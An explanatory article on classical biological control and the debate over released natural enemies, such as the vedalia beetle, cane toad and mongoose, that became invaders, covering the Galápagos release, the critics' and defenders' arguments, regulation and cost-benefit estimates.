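# Biological control agents that became destructive invaders

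## How a pest's natural enemy is released, and when it counts as an invader

Biological control is the use of living organisms to reduce damage from pests and weeds. The organism may be a predator, a parasite, a disease or, if the pest is a plant, an animal that eats it. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, in *Exotic biological control agents*, trace the practice to Chinese citrus growers, who moved nests of predatory ants into their orchards to kill caterpillars. Its best-known form dates from the late nineteenth century, when governments began to ship pests' natural enemies between continents and release them. Many of the released species died out, some brought serious pests under lasting control, and a few became pests themselves.

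Three of those few come up in almost every discussion of the subject. The rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*) is a predatory snail that officials released on Pacific islands to control the giant African snail. The small Indian mongoose is a carnivore that planters took to sugar-growing islands to kill rats. The cane toad is a large, poisonous toad from the American tropics that sugar growers imported to eat the insects in their cane.

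### Why a newcomer can multiply

A plant or animal carried to a new region often leaves behind the predators, parasites and diseases that held its numbers down at home. More of its young survive, and its population grows. Ecologists call this explanation the enemy release hypothesis. According to the review *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, plants may gain a second advantage, because with fewer insects eating them they can shift resources from defence to growth and seed.

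The evidence for the enemy release hypothesis is uneven. Many field studies have found that introduced populations suffer less grazing, seed loss or parasitism than the same species does in its home range, according to *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis*. But *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?* (2004) found that although introduced species mostly have fewer kinds of enemy than they had at home, they seem to suffer no less from enemies than the native species living beside them. *When the novelty wears off* reports more evidence against the hypothesis than for it, and cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which the release lasted as little as 50 years, since introduced species pick up enemies over time.

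Missing enemies therefore cannot explain every invasion. Someone who wants to import an enemy needs to know that enemies held this particular pest down in its home range, and an experiment can establish that. Cottony cushion scale (*Icerya purchasi*) is a sap-sucking Australian insect that attacks more than 200 kinds of plant but is normally very rare in Australia. Hoddle's *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos* describes trials there in which researchers caged colonies on tree branches to keep natural enemies out. Inside the cages, a significantly larger share of the young survived to adulthood, and the colonies grew.

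### The vedalia beetle in California

Biological control had its founding success against the same insect. It turned up on acacia in Menlo Park, in central California, around 1868, and by 1886 it was devastating the new citrus industry in the south of the state. Growers tried washes and cyanide fumigation without effect, and many abandoned or burned their trees, according to UC Riverside's *Cottony-Cushion Scale*. Charles Valentine Riley, the federal government's chief entomologist, believed that the scale came from Australia and did no harm there because parasites kept it scarce, and he wanted to send someone to collect them. Congress had barred his department from foreign travel, largely to stop Riley's frequent trips to Europe, so he hid the entomologist Albert Koebele in a State Department delegation to an international exposition in Melbourne, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).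 Koebele's travel budget was $2,000.

Koebele went mainly for a parasitic fly, *Cryptochaetum iceryae*, which Frazer Crawford, an entomologist in Adelaide, had found killing the scale. On 15 October 1888, collecting with Crawford in a North Adelaide garden, he noticed a ladybird feeding on a large female scale. This was the vedalia beetle, *Rodolia cardinalis*, which UC IPM's *Natural Enemies Gallery*, a University of California guide, now lists as *Novius cardinalis*. Koebele shipped both insects home, learning as he went that they travelled best on ice. (In one shipment the ice itself broke loose in a gale and crushed most of the cargo.)

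Three shipments of beetles, numbering 28, 44 and 57, reached Los Angeles between the end of November 1888 and late January 1889. Koebele's colleague D. W. Coquillett put all 129 under a tent covering an infested citrus tree in the Wolfskill orchard. By early April they had killed nearly every scale insect on the tree, and one side of the tent was taken down. By 12 June growers across the state had received about 10,500 of their descendants. J. R. Dobbins, who owned 3,200 trees in the San Gabriel Valley, had started with 35 beetles in February and a share of Koebele's last shipment in March. On 31 July he posted a notice that he had no beetles left to give away, because their population had collapsed along with the scale in his orchard.

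Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose from 700 to 2,000 carloads within a year. This increase began with a total of 514 beetles, delivered in several shipments. UC Riverside puts the cost of the beetle project at about $1,500 excluding salaries, and less than $5,000 in total.

The vedalia beetle's biology explains much of the speed. It develops from egg to adult in 18 days at 25°C and can pass through 8 to 12 generations a year, while the scale has 3 or 4. The beetle is also a specialist, a species that feeds on one or a few related kinds of prey, so when the scale ran short it had to keep hunting scale or starve. A generalist, which feeds on many kinds of prey, could have switched to other insects.

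The fly that Riley favoured became the dominant enemy of the scale along the coast, and research has since indicated that it alone would have done equally well in the citrus districts of 1890. Hoddle records that growers disrupted the beetle's control of the scale by spraying DDT in the 1940s and several newer insecticides in later decades, and the scale returned to damaging numbers. Koebele continued exploring for the federal government and for Hawaii but never had another success as large.

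### Settling an enemy, restocking it, or encouraging it

Riley and Koebele's method is now called classical biological control. It involves releasing a foreign natural enemy so that it settles permanently and suppresses a pest. The released organism is the control agent, and the pest or weed it is meant to suppress is the target. Hajek and colleagues count 7,094 such introductions worldwide by 2006, involving 2,677 kinds of invertebrate. About 80 percent of the introductions were against insects and 18 percent against weeds. Introductions often failed, either because the control agent never settled or because it reduced the target only slightly.

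In augmentative control, growers release natural enemies repeatedly and don't expect them to stay. Inundative releases use large numbers, and the released animals themselves kill the pests. Inoculative releases take place early in the season, and the animals' offspring also kill pests. Companies rear and sell more than 230 species, mainly for greenhouses, though about 30 make up over 90 percent of use. *Insect Pest Control from Chemical to Biotechnological Approach* puts the area treated at only about 0.4 percent of the world's cultivated land. In conservation control, farmers change the surroundings to help the natural enemies already present, for instance by sowing flowering borders around a crop, and don't release any.

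Some animals sold for augmentative control, which is meant to end when the grower stops buying them, have escaped from greenhouses and settled outdoors. The best-known case is the harlequin ladybird (*Harmonia axyridis*), a voracious generalist predator that growers used in Europe. It now lives wild across much of the continent, where native ladybirds have declined. The terms "classical" and "augmentative" describe the purpose of a release, which may differ from its outcome.

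### The steps of a classical release

A modern classical release takes far longer than Koebele's. Sheppard, Paynter and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *The Application of Classical Biological Control*, a report for the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on protecting species. One example is the vedalia beetle, which conservation authorities released in the Galápagos Islands more than a century after its release in California. Cottony cushion scale had appeared there in 1982 and spread to at least 15 of the 18 main islands, and it was stunting or possibly killing at least 62 native plant species.

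A biological control programme starts with choosing a target, which is partly a political decision. Some gardeners grow plants that other people consider weeds, programmes commonly run for more than ten years, and their effects can extend across a continent. Sheppard and colleagues therefore advise winning broad agreement before starting, and Australia has a statute for cases where some people still object. In the Galápagos, a technical committee concluded in 1996 that insecticides could not solve the pest problem and that the authorities should consider biological control.

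Explorers then survey the target's native range for its enemies. They prefer areas whose climate resembles the destination's, and ideally they return over several years, since an enemy that is scarce in one season may be common in the next. They also need to identify what they collect accurately, because misidentification has led to the release of species that nobody had formally assessed. The Galápagos team could skip most of this work because the beetle already had a long record of use against the scale. Australian government entomologists collected a fresh stock in Brisbane in 1999.

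The candidates next go into quarantine, usually in the receiving country. Staff learn to rear them, rid the colony of parasites and diseases, study the life cycle, and test the host range (the species a control agent can feed or breed on). In the Galápagos, researchers offered the beetle 16 other kinds of insect in a purpose-built laboratory. A regulator then rules on the application, generally after public comment and scientific review. Permission to release the beetle came in 2002.

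A release can be small because it only has to start a population. The control agent is established once that population sustains itself without further releases. As evidence of establishment, Sheppard and colleagues look for several generations in the field and rising local numbers. The agent then spreads on its own or is carried to new sites by people. The Galápagos team released beetles on 11 islands. In heavily infested mangroves on one of them, scale numbers fell sharply within 12 weeks. Surveyors who returned in 2009 found the beetle attacking scale on Champion, an island where nobody had released it.

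### A planned invasion

The arrival on Champion was a success. A classical release works only if the control agent breeds and spreads unaided, and Sheppard and colleagues warn that releases "are likely to be uncontrollable" as a result. Invasive species also breed and spread unaided, and *Rethinking biological control programs as planned invasions* (Abram and Moffat, 2018) starts from this similarity. In *Parallel concepts and future opportunities across the biological control and invasion sciences*, Cuthbert, Baso and colleagues find that much the same factors favour both control agents and invasive species, including the number of individuals that arrive, how often they arrive, and their genetic diversity. The practical difference is that the people running a release know these factors and can choose them.

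Quarantine makes a control agent even more like the pest it is meant to control. Because the colony has been cleared of parasites and diseases, it arrives without some of its own enemies, and the pest may have multiplied for the same reason.

According to Koebele, the vedalia beetle reached Auckland, New Zealand, by chance while the scale was destroying plants there, and within about two years it had cleared the scale from nearly the whole district. This accidental arrival had the same result as the planned release in California. When the Galápagos authorities considered importing the beetle, the proposal was controversial partly because the species, in Hoddle's words, "would likely be invasive".

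Spread alone does not make a species an invader under the Convention on Biological Diversity, however. Its definition covers species whose introduction or spread outside their natural range "threatens biological diversity". A control agent that spreads and harms nothing but its target falls outside it. Three tests separate that outcome from a destructive invasion:

1. Did the control agent spread beyond its purpose, into places or onto prey that its releasers did not intend?
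2. Did it reduce the populations of species other than the target?
3. Was the harm comparable with the harm that the target was doing?

The spread test depends on whether a control agent has gone beyond its purpose, not on how far it has travelled. The beetles on Champion had followed the scale insects there, so they were still serving their purpose. An agent that leaves the farmland where its target lives and settles in native forest has gone beyond its purpose.

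The population test concerns nontarget effects, meaning any effect of a control agent on species other than its target. These can be direct, when the agent eats the other species, or indirect, when the effect passes through the food web. A species can be eaten occasionally without declining. Heimpel and Cock (2017), in *Shifting paradigms in the history of classical biological control*, count a control agent as harmful only where researchers have documented an effect on whole populations of native species, mostly through field experiments. This rule excludes false alarms, but also any harm that nobody measured. Hajek and colleagues, who defend biological control, admit that proper evaluation has seldom taken place. A lack of recorded harm therefore means little unless researchers looked for it. They did look in the Galápagos, where in 2009 they put the beetle into walk-in cages with native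 plants that carried both the scale and other insects, and it attacked only the scale. Field surveys also found no attacks on other insects.

Comparing harms is the hardest of the three tests, because the benefit and the harm are often measured in different units. The benefit may be the dollar value of a saved orange crop, and the harm the decline of a native snail. Heimpel and Cock point out that the comparison is easier when the target pest threatens native species, since the benefit and the harm then both affect wildlife. Even then, someone has to decide how much one species is worth relative to another. A fair comparison also has to include what people would have done instead, such as spraying insecticide for decades.

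### The dispute

Since 1983, when the entomologist Francis Howarth asked whether classical biological control was a panacea or a Pandora's box, critics have argued that its practitioners released animals with too little evidence of safety. The ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling wrote in 1996 that control agents should be considered "guilty until proven innocent". Defenders cite Heimpel and Cock's tally of 226 insect pests and 57 weeds at least partially controlled, against ten control agents with documented harm. Both sides accept that the mongoose, the toad and the wolfsnail, all among those ten, did harm. They disagree about whether such cases resulted from past carelessness or show a continuing risk, and about how much proof to require before a release that may be irreversible.

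## The case against releasing foreign enemies

Francis Howarth's objection to biological control came out of Hawaii, where people had been introducing foreign animals since the late nineteenth century, with little selection, in the hope of avoiding chemical pesticides. Many believed that this did no environmental harm. Howarth (1983), in *Classical biocontrol*, thought the belief dangerous. In one of his examples, native caterpillars grew scarce, and the native *Odynerus* wasps that ate them became rare and perhaps died out. Hawaii's insect-eating birds also declined, and Howarth counted the loss of native insects, particularly moths, among the main causes. Naturalists suspected that imported parasitoids, insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it, had reduced the caterpillars. If they were right, releases meant to protect crops had also deprived forest birds of food.

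Howarth (1991) argued in *Environmental impacts of classical biological control* that every release carries some risk because suppressing any species affects others, though he accepted that releases had benefited farming, public health and natural ecosystems. He therefore held that anyone choosing a control method needs a firm knowledge of the ecology and classification of the species involved. He had warned in 1983 that pest control without this knowledge might amount to coping with one crisis after another.

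Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling argued in *How risky is biological control?* (1996) that a control agent should be presumed harmful until shown to be safe. They conceded that few releases had documented victims, but denied that this showed safety, because hardly anyone monitored nontarget species, especially far from the release site, and harm had usually been discovered only through an unlikely series of events. The Ecological Society of America has urged the same approach for quarantine law on all introduced species, in place of rules that keep out only species already known to be harmful.

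### Which premises carry the conclusion

The critics' argument has five premises:

1. A release is permanent.
2. The released organism spreads by itself and can evolve.
3. Few people check what a control agent does after its release, so a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety.
4. Effects that pass through the food web are hard to predict.
5. The people who decide on a release do not bear the losses it causes.

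The case against releasing foreign enemies rests mainly on the premises that releases are permanent and that their effects are poorly monitored. A farmer who regrets an insecticide can stop spraying, but nobody can remove an insect that has settled across an island. If nobody is likely to notice the harm either, testing before release is the main safeguard left, so it makes sense to demand proof of safety from the people proposing the release. Each premise is much weaker without the other. An invading pest is usually permanent too, so permanence also counts against leaving the pest alone. And if people could withdraw a control agent, they could address poor monitoring by improving it.

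Hopper, of the US Department of Agriculture, wrote in *Assessing and Improving the Safety of Introductions for Biological Control* (1998) that he knew of no rigorous study showing that an insect released for biological control had reduced the numbers of a native species. He pointed out that no data supported the insect cases that Howarth, and also Simberloff and Stiling, had cited as declines. He admitted that researchers had rarely looked for such effects, but thought the harm could not be remotely as large as that from other human activities. He argued that officials monitor legally endangered species and would probably notice a new threat to them, most endangered insects and plants are losing their habitat, and many insects breed fast enough to withstand a new enemy.

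That reassurance does not apply to a species that nobody monitors. By 2003, Hopper's main claim also had a counterexample. In *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?*, Louda, Pemberton and colleagues (2003) described a weevil that had been released against foreign thistles and, after reaching Nebraska, led to a steep decline in a native thistle. They could measure the effect because ecologists were studying that thistle before the weevil arrived, the kind of luck Simberloff and Stiling had in mind.

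A control agent that spreads is a danger only if it reaches something else it can eat, as happened in Hawaii. Louda and colleagues describe a survey of a remote native forest on Kauai, 1,200 metres up, where two ecologists collected 2,112 caterpillars and reared them to see what emerged. Of the 216 parasitoids that emerged, 83 percent belonged to three species released for biological control, mostly to protect lowland farms. Only 3 percent were native. Parasitoids emerged from about 10 percent of the caterpillars each year, and the released species parasitized up to 28 percent of the caterpillars of some native moths. Nobody knows how this affected the moths' numbers. Two of the three species had arrived in Hawaii in 1942, so the worst damage may have occurred before the survey.

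The evidence that control agents evolve new diets is much weaker. Louda and colleagues found none in their ten cases, though nobody had collected the genetic data needed to settle the question. Most of the control agents that took up new hosts seem to have had the ability all along. In Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?*, published in November 2025, Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden argued that many insects faced with starvation will evolve to eat a slightly different plant. George Heimpel, a biological control researcher, accepted that a specialist may shift to a very close relative of its target but knew of no record of one moving to something entirely new. The possibility of evolution is a reason to keep watching after a release, but it gives little ground for refusing one.

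Food-web effects are harder to dismiss. Van Driesche and Hoddle (1997), in *Should arthropod parasitoids and predators be subject to host range testing*, give an example from Britain, where the myxoma virus killed large numbers of rabbits. With fewer rabbits grazing, the vegetation changed, which may have contributed to the decline of the rare butterfly *Maculinea arion*. The butterfly depends on one kind of ant, which in turn depends on the height of the vegetation. Testing which animals the virus could infect would not have revealed this risk. Hopper noted that ecologists disagree about how far such effects spread. Some compare a community to clockwork, in which any disturbance affects the whole mechanism, and others to a pile of seashells, in which removing one shifts only its neighbours.

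However, if food webs are so unpredictable that no test can rule out an indirect effect, nobody can prove that any agent is safe, and Simberloff and Stiling's rule becomes a ban on releasing control agents. The same objection applies to using insecticides or leaving pests uncontrolled, since both also have indirect effects.

The claim about who bears the losses is more about how releases are decided than about the animal released. In Australia, graziers wanted to get rid of *Echium plantagineum* because it poisons sheep, while beekeepers wanted to keep it for its nectar. Both groups had money at stake and could argue their case. Native moths seldom have defenders with a comparable stake, as the history of the parasitic fly *Compsilura concinnata* shows. Entomologists began releasing it in North America in 1906 against the gypsy moth and another foreign pest. In 1915 the Department of Agriculture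 started a 15-year programme that reared more than 300,000 wild caterpillars and found the fly in two-thirds of the well-sampled species. The fly's sponsors saw its wide diet as a bonus because it let the fly spread ahead of the gypsy moth, and releases continued until 1986.

Researchers later put out caterpillars of two native giant silk moths in Massachusetts, and the fly killed 81 percent of the caterpillars of one species and 67.5 percent of the other. Habitat loss and insecticide may also have contributed to the silk moths' decline, and it is still unclear how they have survived about 95 years of attack. The follow-up on this release was unusually thorough, but it changed nothing for decades because the people in charge did not count the deaths of native moths as a loss.

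### Ten releases with measured effects

Louda and colleagues chose their ten projects, three against weeds and seven against insects, because researchers had quantified their nontarget effects. They warn that the sample is not random and cannot show how often harm occurs.

The first of their ten patterns is that close relatives of the target were the most likely to be attacked. In the weed projects, every nontarget plant attacked belonged to the target's genus or tribe (a group of related genera). Enemies released against insects attacked a wider range of species, sometimes across a whole order, partly because entomologists had seldom looked for specialist enemies.

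Laboratory tests were good at identifying which species a control agent could live on but poor at predicting which ones it would damage outdoors, and they erred in both directions. Wasps released against the cabbage white butterfly developed successfully in a native woodland butterfly in the laboratory but left it alone in the field, because they don't search in closed woodland. The weevil *Larinus planus*, a European species that had reached North America by accident, produced no adults on native thistles in 1990 tests, and the researcher concluded that it was unlikely to build up significant populations on them. Agencies then distributed it against Canada thistle. In Colorado it destroyed 75 percent of the main seed-producing flower heads of the uncommon Tracy's thistle and had no effect on Canada thistle nearby. Tracy's thistle apparently flowered when the weevil was ready to lay its eggs.

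The recorded harm ranged from negligible to devastating, but few studies had followed whole populations, so in most cases its size was unknown. Blame was also hard to assign. On the island of Hawaii, a parasitic fly released against a crop pest attacked 25 to 42 percent of adult native koa bugs at some sites at least 10 kilometres from any farm. But accidentally introduced ants and spiders were killing more koa bugs than the control agents were.

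Rare species are in particular danger because a control agent that feeds on an abundant pest stays numerous however scarce its other prey becomes, and it can wipe out the scarce species without going hungry. Ecologists call this apparent competition because one prey species harms another by feeding a shared enemy. A control agent that barely reduces its target may therefore be the worst kind, since both remain plentiful. Control agents also enter natural habitats far from farms, their effects can pass through the food web, and they can disturb whole groups of species. Predicting harm requires population data, and evidence on evolution is missing.

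Louda and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. Avoid foreign generalists.
2. Expand host-range testing, and include native species that the control agent might attack.
3. Study the control agent's habits in the field, such as where it searches and how far it travels.
4. Measure the likely effect on populations, since a count of species attacked cannot show whether any will decline.
5. Consider ecological risk when choosing the target, and be wary of weeds with close native relatives.
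6. Prefer the specialists most likely to work.

These are proposals for reform. The authors concluded that their cases showed how to make biological control safer, a more modest conclusion than Howarth's title suggests.

### Hoddle's reply

Louda and Stiling argued the critics' case again in *Conservation Biology* in 2004. Hoddle replied in the same issue with *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests*. He relied mainly on an analysis of 68 studies of insect populations, which had found that the most successful programmes form short, simple food chains, because the pest and its imported enemy have few links to native species. A specialist enemy then declines with its prey, as the vedalia beetle did in California.

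Hoddle then disputed the critics' examples, two thistle-feeding weevils whose damage they had called unexpected. He answered that both were known to breed on a variety of thistles, so the fault lay in regulation and in what people valued in the 1960s. This defends the tests but concedes the critics' complaint about who decides. The explanation about 1960s values also fits only one of the weevils, since agencies were spreading *Larinus planus* in the 1990s.

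He also objected to counting the cactus moth (*Cactoblastis cactorum*), which now eats native prickly pears in Florida, because nobody had deliberately released it in North America. That is true of the mainland, but people had released it on the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957 to control native cacti, so a critic who worries about spread has reason to include it.

Hoddle's argument about deer mice was stronger. By his account, Louda and Stiling had claimed that mouse populations grew two to three times faster where the mice could eat flies released to control knapweed, a rangeland weed. The original study showed that mice moved into patches with many flies and left when the flies ran short, but it did not show any decline in native plants or mammals. He also cited field studies that cleared several suspected agents, including a wasp blamed for declines in two New Zealand butterflies.

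Hoddle's paper closed the exchange in that issue. He granted that the critics' most important point was about ineffective control agents with many links to native species, and that nobody understood such effects well. He estimated that testing the case of the mice properly would take more than ten years of sampling. Both sides wanted narrowly specialized agents and targets with few native relatives, but they still disagreed about how much confidence a good host-range test should give.

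### The burden of proof moves

For most of the twentieth century, someone who wanted to import an insect's enemy had to prove very little. According to Van Driesche and Hoddle, importers usually checked that it attacked the pest and did not attack the pest's other parasitoids or threaten control agents already at work on weeds. Testing on native insects was rare. Weed specialists had tested their agents for decades because officials recognised the risk to other plants. By 1997, only a few countries, notably Australia and New Zealand, had begun similar tests on enemies of insects. Van Driesche and Hoddle favoured a modest expansion of testing on continents and more testing for islands, but urged caution about making it compulsory.

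American law was slow to change. Strong and Pemberton (2000), in *Biological control of invading species*, complained that it rested on old statutes meant to keep out farm pests, which did little to protect native invertebrates. Federal regulators also apparently issued permits to move *Larinus planus* between states without formal evaluation by the scientific panel that advises on such releases.

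Louda and colleagues reported that by 2003 many countries had environmental laws that restricted introducing foreign species into natural ecosystems without evidence that it would do no harm. These laws are close to Simberloff and Stiling's rule. The European Union's treaties make precaution a principle of environmental policy, and its Habitats Directive requires member states to regulate deliberate releases of foreign species so that the releases do not harm native wildlife, and to ban them where necessary.

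In the United States, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, now largely decides whether an agent can be released. Applicants send it an environmental assessment and host-range results for native and commercially important species, Undark reported in 2025. The service then consults an expert panel, other agencies, Native American communities and the public. Testing and permits together take 3 to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million. The number of new releases has fallen, and Heimpel told Undark that many people think the balance has shifted a little too far towards avoiding risk.

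The same argument took place earlier in Hawaii. Messing complained that permits there often took longer than the three years most research grants last, and that some trained experts no longer attempted projects. *Biocontrol in Hawaii*, a response by Holland, Christensen and colleagues (2008), drew attention to the islands' high rate of recent extinctions.

Follow-up after release has improved much less than testing before it. Heimpel and Mark Wright, an insect ecologist in Hawaii, told Undark that American researchers still do too little of it, and Heimpel blamed funding, which is easier to get while a pest is still causing damage. New Zealand pays for years of monitoring and for nationwide surveys of nontarget attack. According to the weed researcher Quentin Paynter, these have found no major harm to crops or native species, only occasional attacks that the earlier tests should have caught,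 and researchers have used those cases to improve the tests.

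## The case for releasing them, and the cost of doing nothing

Practitioners answer the demand for proof of safety by pointing to the damage pests do when left alone. In 2005 a foreign gall wasp reached Hawaii and began laying eggs in the young growth of the wiliwili, a native tree and a key part of the islands' endangered dry forest. Trees lost their leaves and died, and botanists stored seed in case the species disappeared. In 2008 researchers at the state's agriculture department released an African wasp whose young eat the gall wasp's young, and the release worked. Mark Wright told Undark that if people had done nothing, the trees would "potentially be extinct now".

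Simberloff and Stiling's presumption of guilt guards against releasing a harmful control agent, but not against refusing one that would have worked. After such a refusal, the pest goes on killing native species, farmers lose crops, and insecticides poison wildlife. This harm is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the agent would have done.

The critics agree that invaders do great harm. Simberloff et al. (2024) cite global costs of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Undark cites a 2023 report that found invaders to be a major factor in three out of five recorded extinctions of plants and animals. But these figures cover invaders of every kind, and the share of the damage that natural enemies could prevent depends on how often releases work.

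### What counts as a success

Heimpel and Cock used fairly lenient criteria for their tally of 226 insect pests and 57 weeds. They counted an insect pest if records show at least partial control in at least one country, and a weed if at least one control agent had a heavy impact on it regionally or more widely. They generally counted each target only once, however many countries benefited, so the tally understates what the most widely used agents have achieved. It also leaves out places where an agent that worked elsewhere failed.

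Biological control agents often fail to control their targets. Most of the insect records come from BIOCAT, a database kept by the non-profit research organisation CABI. In *Trends in the classical biological control of insect pests by insects*, Cock (who works at CABI), Murphy and colleagues (2016) counted 6,158 introductions against 588 pest species up to the end of 2010. About a third of the introductions led to establishment, and one in ten produced satisfactory control. The success rate is higher when counted by pest, with 172 species, or 29 percent, satisfactorily controlled. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* reports that 74 percent of the agent species released against insects and their relatives, and 62 percent of those released against weeds, failed to achieve even some control.

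The practitioners' case therefore depends on a minority of successes bringing enough benefit to outweigh the failures. This is plausible financially, since a failed project costs little beyond research and shipping. But the ecological harm from a failure can be greater, since control agents that establish themselves without controlling their targets may be the most harmful kind.

### Native plants in the Galápagos

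Most early successes protected crops, timber or grazing land. In 1962, South Africa released two seed-feeding insects against *Hakea sericea*, a shrub invading the fynbos, a vegetation type with many unique plants. This was the first release mainly for conservation, and most others date from the 1980s or later. The vedalia beetle's release in the Galápagos is one of the best-studied.

Cottony cushion scale infested 80 native or endemic plant species there, according to a later count than the one that first prompted action. Nineteen were on the international Red List of threatened species, and ten of those were endangered or critically endangered. The Global Invasive Species Database describes blackened, dying mangroves around the town of Puerto Ayora. The damage also seems to have reached animals. On one volcano, researchers linked the decline of an endemic shrub to losses among endemic moths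 and butterflies.

The conservation authorities released 2,206 adult beetles between 2002 and 2005. Hoddle, Crespo Ramírez and colleagues later returned to three sites where surveyors had counted the scale before the release, and reported the results in *Post release evaluation of Rodolia cardinalis* (2013). They searched each plant for one minute and found about 98 percent fewer adult scale insects on white mangrove and about 90 percent fewer on *Parkinsonia aculeata*, a small tree. On *Acacia macracantha*, numbers fell by about 55 percent at one site and did not change significantly at a drier one. On a sand-dune shrub, the scale kept returning in waves, each followed by a wave of beetles. In towns, foreign ants that feed on the scale's sugary waste probably protected it from the beetle.

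The study compared the same places years apart and had no beetle-free island as a control, so it cannot rule out other causes, such as weather. But scale numbers on the mangroves collapsed within 12 weeks of the release, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Surveyors on the island of Isabela also checked two kinds of endangered plant that the scale had attacked. They found no scale on all 37 plants of one kind, and scale on only one of 33 plants of the other.

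The evidence on safety is also strong, though the cage trials left out one insect that the beetle has been recorded eating. In the walk-in cages, the team watched 31 foraging beetles for 22 hours. The beetles met scale insects 166 times and attacked or ate them 53 times. They met five other kinds of small invertebrate 185 times and ignored them every time. Outdoors, sticky traps caught 228 vedalia beetles, 218 of them on trees with scale. But according to slides from the University of California's Center for Invasive Species Research, the beetle also ate *Margarodes similis*, an insect in the same family as the scale, in quarantine. That insect feeds on roots inside a protective cyst, so the beetle could reach it only after it emerged.

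Some of the evaluators had also worked on the release. They wrote that good results would reassure park officials and help other projects win approval. They still published their finding that the beetle had made no difference to one of the acacias.

### A wasp against cassava mealybug

The cassava mealybug (*Phenacoccus manihoti*), a sap-sucking insect, appeared in what were then Zaire and Congo in the early 1970s and spread across nearly all of Africa's cassava-growing land. Cassava, a starchy root, is a staple for many of the continent's poorest people, and Heimpel and Cock write that the mealybug threatened widespread food shortages. From 1981, the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture and its partners released a parasitic wasp from South America, *Apoanagyrus lopezi*, at about 150 sites in 20 countries. *Biological control of the cassava mealybug in Africa* (Neuenschwander,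 2001) reports that the wasp settled in 26 countries and reduced the pest satisfactorily in most farmers' fields.

To value this, an economist has to estimate what would have happened without the wasp. In *Economics of biological control of cassava mealybug in Africa*, Zeddies, Schaab and colleagues (2001) found that the mealybug destroyed about 80 percent of the crop in its first year. Even without the wasp, losses fell over five years to about 40 percent in savanna and highlands and 20 percent in rainforest, because farmers planted hardier varieties and local predators, mainly ladybirds, learned to eat the mealybug. They credited the wasp only with reducing the remaining loss. In savanna, the wasp did nothing in its first year, saved 25 percent of the normal yield in its second, and 37 percent from the third year on.

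They then calculated the benefit for each country, year and ecological zone:

benefit = harvest × share of the harvest in areas the wasp had reached × fraction of yield saved × 0.3 × price × discount factor

The 0.3 converts fresh cassava to dry weight, and the discount factor converts sums from different years to 1994 values at 6 percent interest. On a hectare of savanna that would yield 8 tonnes without the pest, the mealybug would still destroy 3.2 tonnes after the farmers and predators had adapted. The wasp prevents almost 3 tonnes of that loss, worth about $80 before discounting at the world price of $90 per dry tonne. Using the first year's losses as the baseline would have about doubled the estimated benefit.

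The benefit came to $9.4 billion across 27 countries over 40 years, against costs of $46.9 million, a ratio of about 200 to 1. The ratio rose to between 370 and 740 at the higher prices cassava fetches within Africa. The benefit would have been $8 billion if the lost cassava had instead been replaced with locally grown maize, and $20.2 billion if it had been replaced with imported cassava.

The 40 years ran from 1974 to 2013, so much of the total was a forecast when Zeddies and colleagues published it. They assumed that the wasp would stay equally effective and that, without it, farmers would have stopped adapting after the first five years. If plant breeders had later produced resistant varieties, less of the benefit would be due to the wasp. Two of the four authors had worked at the institute that ran the programme. But even if the true benefit were only a tenth of the estimate, the programme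 would have repaid its cost 20 times over.

A release can be worth funding even though most fail. Planners who gave the wasp only a one-in-ten chance of success, the average for introductions, could still have expected a return of about 20 to 1. But the formula leaves out harm to native species, so even a very high return doesn't address the critics' main objection.

### The Asia-Pacific record

In Fiji the target was coconut scale, another sap-sucking insect. In 1928 entomologists introduced ladybirds from Trinidad and parasitic wasps about a millimetre long. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Biological control helps regulate invasive pest threats in key food crops* (2020), the scale stopped being an economic problem on all the main islands within nine months, and after 18 months it was hard to find.

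Kris Wyckhuys, an entomologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues searched the BIOCAT database for a century of such cases. They found 75 introductions that had fully or partly controlled 43 invasive pests in the Asia-Pacific region, and they valued the benefit to farms at $14.6 billion to $19.5 billion a year. By their account, improved rice varieties, the best-known product of the Green Revolution, brought Asia about $4.5 billion a year. Wyckhuys and Wenwu Zhou describe the work in *Invertebrate catalysts of a Greener Revolution*.

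A few crops make up most of the total. Cosmos' *Natural pest control is saving billions* quotes the study's figures for cassava, banana and coconut, where biological control recovered up to 73, 81 and 100 percent of the lost yield. Pests had cost those three crops up to $6.8 billion, $4.3 billion and $8.2 billion. Together these losses come close to the upper estimate for all 43 pests, so an error in the estimate for one of these crops would change the total considerably.

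The study was designed to count only successful introductions, so it measures their value but cannot show whether the practice as a whole did more good than harm. Wyckhuys and Zhou accept that some releases went badly. They write that the ecological damage from mosquitofish, which troops carried between Pacific islands in the Second World War, outweighed the benefits, and they blame people who ignored good practice. The study is also not independent of Heimpel and Cock's tally. Both draw on BIOCAT, and *Pesticide-free crop protection yields up to US$ 20 billion/year benefits in Asia-Pacific* (2020) records that Cock helped to collect the Asia-Pacific data.

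### Why releases declined

Heimpel and Cock dated each success by the year the agent was first released. Successful first introductions fell from 4.0 a year between 1978 and 1997 to 1.2 a year between 1998 and 2012. They call the probable result an opportunity cost, meaning the benefit people gave up by not making releases that would have worked. They did not estimate its size, but if the earlier rate had continued through 2012, there would have been about 42 more successes.

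The true shortfall is probably smaller, because some control agents take many years to show results. In Montana, insects released against spotted knapweed may have begun to suppress it properly only after about 30 years, once the supply of its seeds in the soil had run down. Some releases made after 1998 may therefore still succeed. Heimpel and Cock also warn that records for the most recent decade were incomplete.

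They attribute this to a "risk era" in biological control that began around 1991, the year of Howarth's second paper, when regulators and researchers turned their attention from benefits to possible harm. Stricter rules seem to have kept out some useful agents. Undark reported that Hariet Hinz of CABI and her colleagues reviewed agents that had successfully controlled weeds and identified several that officials would probably reject today.

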